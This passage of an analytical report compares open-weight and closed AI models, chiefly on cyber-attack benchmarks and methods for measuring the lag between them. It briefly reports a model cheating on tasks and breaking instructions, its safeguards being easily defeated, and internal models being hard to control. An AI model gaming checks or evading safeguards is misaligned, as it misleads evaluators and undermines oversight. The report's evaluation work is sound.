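| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | Close to the early version of Mythos Preview at exploits, well behind the version partners received |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | Closed | Ahead of Mythos 5 in a simulated attack on a company network |
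| Kimi K3 | July | Open-weight | 32% on ExploitBench, with no complete exploits |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open-weight | 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5; 54.4% on ExploitBench |

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, because training a model takes months and GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, again without opening it to the general public. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got further than Mythos 5 in a simulated attack designed by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had taken the lead on that test less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If closed models had followed Epoch AI's trend, they would have reached Mythos Preview's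 level in about November.

For open-weight models, the answer depends on the test. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 0.7 points higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym. CyberGym gives a model a description of a known flaw in a program, and the model has to use that flaw to crash the program. Epoch AI considers the test nearly saturated. Leading models cause some crash more than 95% of the time, so their remaining failures probably often come from using a different flaw from the one described. A 0.7-point lead is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is more skilled.

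ExploitBench is harder. It uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers, and awards points for each of 16 capabilities on the way to running any code the attacker chooses, so a model can earn many points without completing an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% when tested by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. But it completed none of the exploits, while leading American models completed 20 of the 41, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Zhipu reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3, more than double its previous model's score, but that average doesn't show how many exploits GLM-5.3 completed.

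Other results also suggest caution. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular recorded successful multistage attacks by GLM-5.3 but also found it breaking instructions. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would count such cheating as success.

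Anthropic nevertheless treats GLM-5.3 as the kind of model it had expected. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own, but they do not say that the two are equally good. Anthropic has a commercial reason not to exaggerate a competitor's model, but the warning also supports its case for restricting Chinese developers.

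### Whether keeping it private helped

Anthropic says it has not observed distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Copiers would have needed access through an approved organisation, so the restriction probably removed the easiest route. But withholding Mythos Preview could not stop rivals from having their own models practise security tasks in controlled environments, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also could not stop them from learning from other companies' models, as Zhipu allegedly did in its hacking project.

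Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had progressed too far for restrictions on Mythos to matter. This was premature, since in July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model for hacking, to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The argument became stronger in late August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of safety testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights were released under the permissive MIT licence. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

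Defenders therefore had four to five months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and they used that time to find thousands of flaws. Nobody can tell how much sooner a comparable open-weight model would have appeared if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone.

### Measuring the lag in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test to match open-weight models with closed models that performed about equally well, then compares their release dates.

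The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or finding a weakness in a website. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest 8 normally require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

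The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a network. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks the security skill for the next step.

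In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index. An earlier study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder in April, used 291 tasks and put open models 5.7 months behind.

| Published | Open-weight models | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
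| April 2026 | Several | 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| July 2026 | Models released January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 separate tasks | 4 and 5 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of many benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

AISI's range of four to seven months overlaps with Epoch AI's range of six to seven, so the two estimates may be consistent, though they measure different things. AISI ran its own tests under the same conditions for every model, while Epoch AI combined published results from many testers, including AISI. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure exploits, the area where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead, while AISI's 70 tasks cover a wider mix.

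The gap between two models can also depend on how many tokens they are allowed to use, because a larger allowance may help one more than the other. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. AISI checked whether the allowance affected its comparison by repeating its separate tasks with up to 50 million tokens each, and the same closed models remained the closest matches.

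The two estimates also cover different periods. The open-weight models in AISI's estimate had caught up with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump in April. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon anyone will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. After a jump, it is also unclear how to define the lag. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in February and 70 in April, and an open-weight model scores 60 in August. The lag is six months if measured from the February model, four months if measured from the April model, and five months if measured from a straight line drawn between the two.

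Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview also depends on the date from which its lag of six to seven months is counted. Counting back from GLM-5.3's August launch gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared, so GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up. Counting back from when Epoch AI published its estimate gives mid-March to mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up. In May, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for AI capabilities in general.

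### What a withheld model still reveals

Anthropic's announcement showed rivals that a language model could build difficult exploits on its own, and roughly how well Mythos Preview did on public benchmarks. Anthropic also hinted at the method by attributing these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. A competitor that believed this could expect its own work on coding to produce hacking skills too. There is no direct evidence that the announcement influenced Zhipu, but it came four months before GLM-5.3's launch, which was enough time for it to have done so.

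Google, a competitor, was a launch partner and could study how Mythos Preview behaved. Anthropic also published the price partners would pay after their free use ran out, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which is a weak clue to the model's size. Software fixes leak information too, because others can use a published fix to find the flaw it removes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists research that confirms this.

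### Models used only inside a company

A company gives away much less if it keeps a model secret and uses it only for its own work. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer think the strongest models can be released safely. Some believe the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back.

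The employees' concern is safety, but keeping a model internal could also affect competition. If the model speeds up AI research, its owner can use it to build the next model sooner. Suppose it makes the leader's research *s* times as fast, and a rival needs *D* months to build an equally useful model. During that time the leader gains

$$(s - 1) \times D$$

months of extra progress. With a speed of 1.25 and a delay of six months, the lead grows by 1.5 months. If the leader uses the extra progress to build a still better research model before the rival catches up, *s* rises and the lead grows faster. Outsiders who compare only public models would not see this, and might even conclude that the gap was closing.

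OpenAI's figures provide some evidence that AI can do part of this work. On 18 November, the company reported that in October its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

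These figures do not mean that research is nearly twice as fast. If agents take over a share *f* of all the work and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 - f}$$

so a speed of 1.25 requires agents to take over a fifth of everything. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that its staff chose to hand over, not a share of all research. People still have to check the results and repeat failed tasks, and many experiments have to wait for computing power however quickly an agent writes the code. The advantage is also private only if the agents run on unreleased models. When OpenAI sells the same model, rivals can use it for their own research.

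A model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly, so its owner must fund it from other products or from investors. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-5, which was sold publicly, did not earn back the research spending that led up to its launch. The owner of an unreleased model also learns less about how it fails in real work. Project Glasswing reduced both problems, since partners reported on Mythos Preview's mistakes and were due to pay for it later. A company can also keep some revenue by selling an older model while using a newer one internally, but it risks losing customers to a rival that sells its best model.

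Rivals may also develop the same capabilities independently, as OpenAI did in cybersecurity. Secrecy can't prevent this, and if two developers both keep such models secret, each may think it is ahead because it doesn't know about the other's model.

A company that keeps a model from the public also gives up outside scrutiny, unless it lets outsiders test the model, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. If no outsider has access, only the company's own staff can find the model's faults or check how far ahead it is. Testers who had only the early version of Mythos Preview thought GPT-5.5 had almost caught up, and AISI's tests of the later version helped to correct them.

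## How long closed models have stayed ahead

Most attempts since 2024 to measure general ability have put open-weight models between two and ten months behind the best closed models available to the public. Much of that range comes from the choice of tests and dates. Open-weight developers have matched one closed model after another, but by then the leading companies have usually released better ones.

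### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lead is to take an open-weight model's score and find the first day a closed model had scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to major releases since May 2024, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached this level on its release, 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

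By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Fable 5.1, up from 64, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Neither model's score had changed. The 64-day figure measures how long an open-weight developer took to match Fable 5.1, and the 93-day figure measures how old that level of ability had become. Counting to 23 October, when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, would give 52 days.

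The lag therefore grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model appears. If each new model is *L* days behind when it comes out and the next one arrives *R* days later, the average lag over time is

$$L + \frac{R}{2}$$

With *L* at 64 and *R* at 100, that is 114 days. So an average over all days is longer than an average over release days, even for the same models.

In its article on Kimi K3, scaling01 calls this kind of lag backward-looking because it counts back from the follower. A forward-looking lag counts forward from the leader's release until another model catches up. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro had passed it on the Progress Index by 4 November, so Fable 5's lead over open-weight models lasted up to 148 days. That is more than twice K3.1 Pro's own backward-looking lag, because K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 and matched its successor at the same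 time.

The forward-looking lag for the newest closed models can only be forecast. In July, scaling01 extended the trends for US and Chinese models and projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

The next table gives Raschka's lags as of the day the weights came out. Raschka names the closed model for the last two rows. For the other rows, the table lists the closed model whose release date fits the lag.

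| Open-weight model | Weights published | Closed model it matched | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 |

### Comparing models that took different tests

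Few tests stay useful for long. One that separated the best models in 2023 is now so easy that every new model gets nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical framework that places models and tests from different years on one scale. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, uses a simple model of the same kind. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

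$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A model with an ability of 1 should then solve 73% of questions with a difficulty of 0 and 27% of those with a difficulty of 2. If a newer model were tested only on the harder questions and solved half of them, its ability would be 2. The two models can be compared without having been given the same test, as long as enough other models have been given both tests.

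Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate of this type, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works similarly. The indexes include different tests, and their users apply different standards for when a follower has caught up.

Epoch AI published its first average from this index in October 2025. It found that open-weight models had been about three months behind on average since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months). In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months.

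The rise from three to four months is weak evidence that the gap widened, because Epoch AI changed its method. The first study measured how much later an open-weight model reached each score. The second measured the lag on every day from 1 January to 28 May, so it also counted the time between releases.

In both studies, Epoch AI used a lenient rule that counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not statistically distinguishable from the closed model's. In the first study, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126. If open-weight models had to score higher than the closed model, the 2026 average would be six months instead of four.

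### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

Developers can raise a model's scores on well-known public tests, for instance by training it on similar tasks, without improving it equally at other work. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, suggests how much this can matter. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included tests that are not public, it was about eight months behind and performed like GPT-5.

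| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics, public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and ran V4 Pro on its own cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the difference.

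But the private tests in the table also cover different skills from the public ones. They are hard enough to separate the best models, while all three models score close to full marks in contest mathematics. Training towards public tests may therefore explain only part of the gap.

A broader comparison from about the same time had a similar result. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The comparison measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each score threshold, with thresholds usually five percentage points apart. Some of the difference could come from the outside companies that run open-weight models for testers, since a badly configured service can lower a model's score. Several of the "private" tests had also been partly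 exposed to developers of closed models, which could have inflated those models' scores.

Counting from release dates also makes the lag look shorter than it is, because a closed model may exist for months before the public can use it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, so a lag counted from the release leaves out about seven months. A fair comparison would also use the date the follower finished its own model, but developers rarely publish those dates.

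### Five lags for one model

The choice of benchmark affected the reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which is building the visible part of a website. Before that, American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Front-end coding is an important skill, but K3 was still behind on broader measures.

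| How K3 was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Progress Index, counted to the publication of the weights | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, nearest closed models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, fitted trends | 6.1 |

The third row is Raschka's result, and scaling01 calculated the others soon after the announcement. K3's score usually fell between those of two closed models, so the "nearest models" rows give the time since each came out. For the "fitted trends" rows, scaling01 drew smooth curves through American and Chinese releases and measured the distance between them. A curve is less sensitive to the date of a single release, but it can hide a sudden jump.

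The first index gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, where K3 was strongest. scaling01 considers the index a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, guesses that K3 was six months behind overall and at least four, which is close to the bottom of the table.

### Whether the lag has shrunk

Ben Cottier studied an earlier case, GPT-3, for Rethink Priorities. DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, but kept it closed. No equally good model had downloadable weights until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper, and researchers had to apply for access. As late as November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

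Cottier estimated that the average project to build such a model spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Meta's final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million in computing, compared with $12 million for OpenAI's two years earlier, partly because newer chips could be up to six times as efficient. With experiments and failed attempts included, the totals were about $6 million for Meta and $49 million for OpenAI.

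The lags of the past two years are far shorter than GPT-3's 23 months, but GPT-3 is a single case, and Cottier found only two explicit attempts to replicate it. Lags should be longer when few developers are trying to catch up.

Evidence about the trend since then is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up faster, with the time they take halving in each new era of language models. They define three eras, each with its own set of tests, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. DeepSeek's updated R1, released in May 2025, matched o1 after 8.5 months. They treat Claude Opus 4.5 as the start of the era of agents, and open-weight models matched it after 4.8 months.

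Three eras are too few to establish such a trend, and the result depends on where each era begins. In the third era, matching GPT-5.2 took six months, longer than it took to match Opus 4.5. Public tests may also make the followers look better than they are. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the researchers' own selection of tests, yet they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

Other estimates show conflicting trends in the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) examined every open-weight model that had set a new record on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, then rose to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. But the comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and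 had grown since. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) described the gap in February as steady at about six months.

Open models' lag behind closed ones clearly fell between GPT-3 and the models of 2024. Since then, the differences between methods of measuring the lag have been as large as any change over time, so there is no firm evidence that it is heading towards zero.

### The argument from computing power

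In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the difference. To do so, they would need something that helps them much more than it helps the leaders. If both sides adopt a method that doubles what they get from their computing power, the leaders still have a tenfold advantage.

A poorer company could try to catch up by inventing better methods, learning the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that inventing better methods will close the gap. Experiments need computing power too, and some inventions, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring larger gains in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

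Followers benefit from learning the leaders' methods, but leaders can also learn from followers, especially those that publish their models. Distillation is the one approach that mainly benefits the poorer company, but the several-fold saving Epoch AI expects from it would not close a tenfold gap.

This argument might seem to imply that followers should fall further and further behind. A simple calculation shows why they need not. Suppose a follower knows the leader's methods but has only 1/*R* of the computing power that the leader used. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of *k* each year, the follower can reach the leader's old level after

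$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln k}\ \text{years}$$

Epoch AI estimates *k* at about six. With a tenfold gap, the lag *t* is 15 months. If distillation makes the follower's computing power three times as effective, *R* falls to 3.3 and the lag to eight months. The lag stays constant as long as *R* and *k* do. Even a hundredfold gap would only double the 15-month lag, because the formula depends on the logarithm of *R*. Similarly, Lambert suggests that open-weight developers have kept closer than many experts expected because each further gain in performance requires a much larger increase in computing power.

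Most measured lags are shorter than 15 months, so the calculation is incomplete. It leaves out growth in the follower's own computing power, and *k* may be higher than six. In the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year*, one participant finds it plausible that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year. At 20-fold, the two results drop to nine and five months. The participant thinks such figures overstate progress in methods, partly because later models are trained more towards the tests.

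One cause of the computing gap is American export controls, which limit which advanced AI chips Chinese companies can buy. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says the controls constrain China "to some extent". Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups also lack capital. Removing the controls would therefore not give every Chinese developer as much computing power as OpenAI.

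Epoch AI expects export controls and limited Chinese chip production to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. It may widen, since American companies are building data centres that will each hold millions of AI chips. The leaders could also extend their advantage by using their best models for research. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, and China may eventually learn to make better chips.

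Access to chips alone doesn't determine how far a model is behind the closed frontier. Amazon runs one of the largest cloud computing businesses and faces no American export controls at home, yet its Ergo model was 177 days behind on 3 December, while K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon may have spent only a small share of its computing power on Ergo, but a company with plenty of chips still has to choose to use them on a model and find methods that work.

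### Physics and other fields with longer lags

Open models can be much further behind in one field than they are on average. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Young and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of unpublished, research-level physics problems, whose answers a developer can't collect from the internet. In spring 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 8% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 30.6%, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*.

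Moonshot's models then improved quickly, with K3 scoring 23% in July and K3.1 Pro 25% in October. But Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 35.7%. If all these scores come from the same version of the test, K3.1 Pro had still not matched GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April. The lag in research physics would then be more than seven months by early December, compared with 93 days on the Progress Index.

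Part of the earlier deficit came from how testers used the model. Hugging Face built software that makes a language model work through physics problems as an agent, which raised the open-weight Kimi K2.6's score from 8% to 21.4% without changing its weights. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher with the same software, at 31.4%.

Open-weight models also trail by more than the general average in some other fields. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, and estimated a similar lag in cybersecurity. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay closest in coding, because there is plenty of public code to learn from and a program can check many of the results.

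### A short lag that persists

Competitors usually match a closed model's abilities within a year, and those abilities then become cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A business that needs a model for a fixed job, such as sorting invoices, can wait until an open-weight model does it well enough, and then has little reason to pay for a better one.

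Meanwhile, people have begun using the best closed models for harder jobs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that much of the progress on advanced tests had required more expensive models. The price of a fixed level of ability can therefore fall while the best available results remain expensive. Lambert sees customers dividing the same way, with some paying for the most capable model and others switching to a cheaper open-weight one once it can do their task.

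Followers can stay a few months behind for years. Lambert considered it most likely that the best open-weight models would continue to trail closed models by six to nine months. Open-weight models have caught up a few times. By Epoch AI's measure, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in July 2024, but OpenAI's o1-mini reopened the gap that September.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that relationship still held, the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models, since 2^(8/5) is about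 3.

As progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. In July, thezvi wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, but that "the months are denser now". If closed models gained points twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to 16 points. By the same rough conversion, closed models could then handle tasks about nine times as long as open models could.
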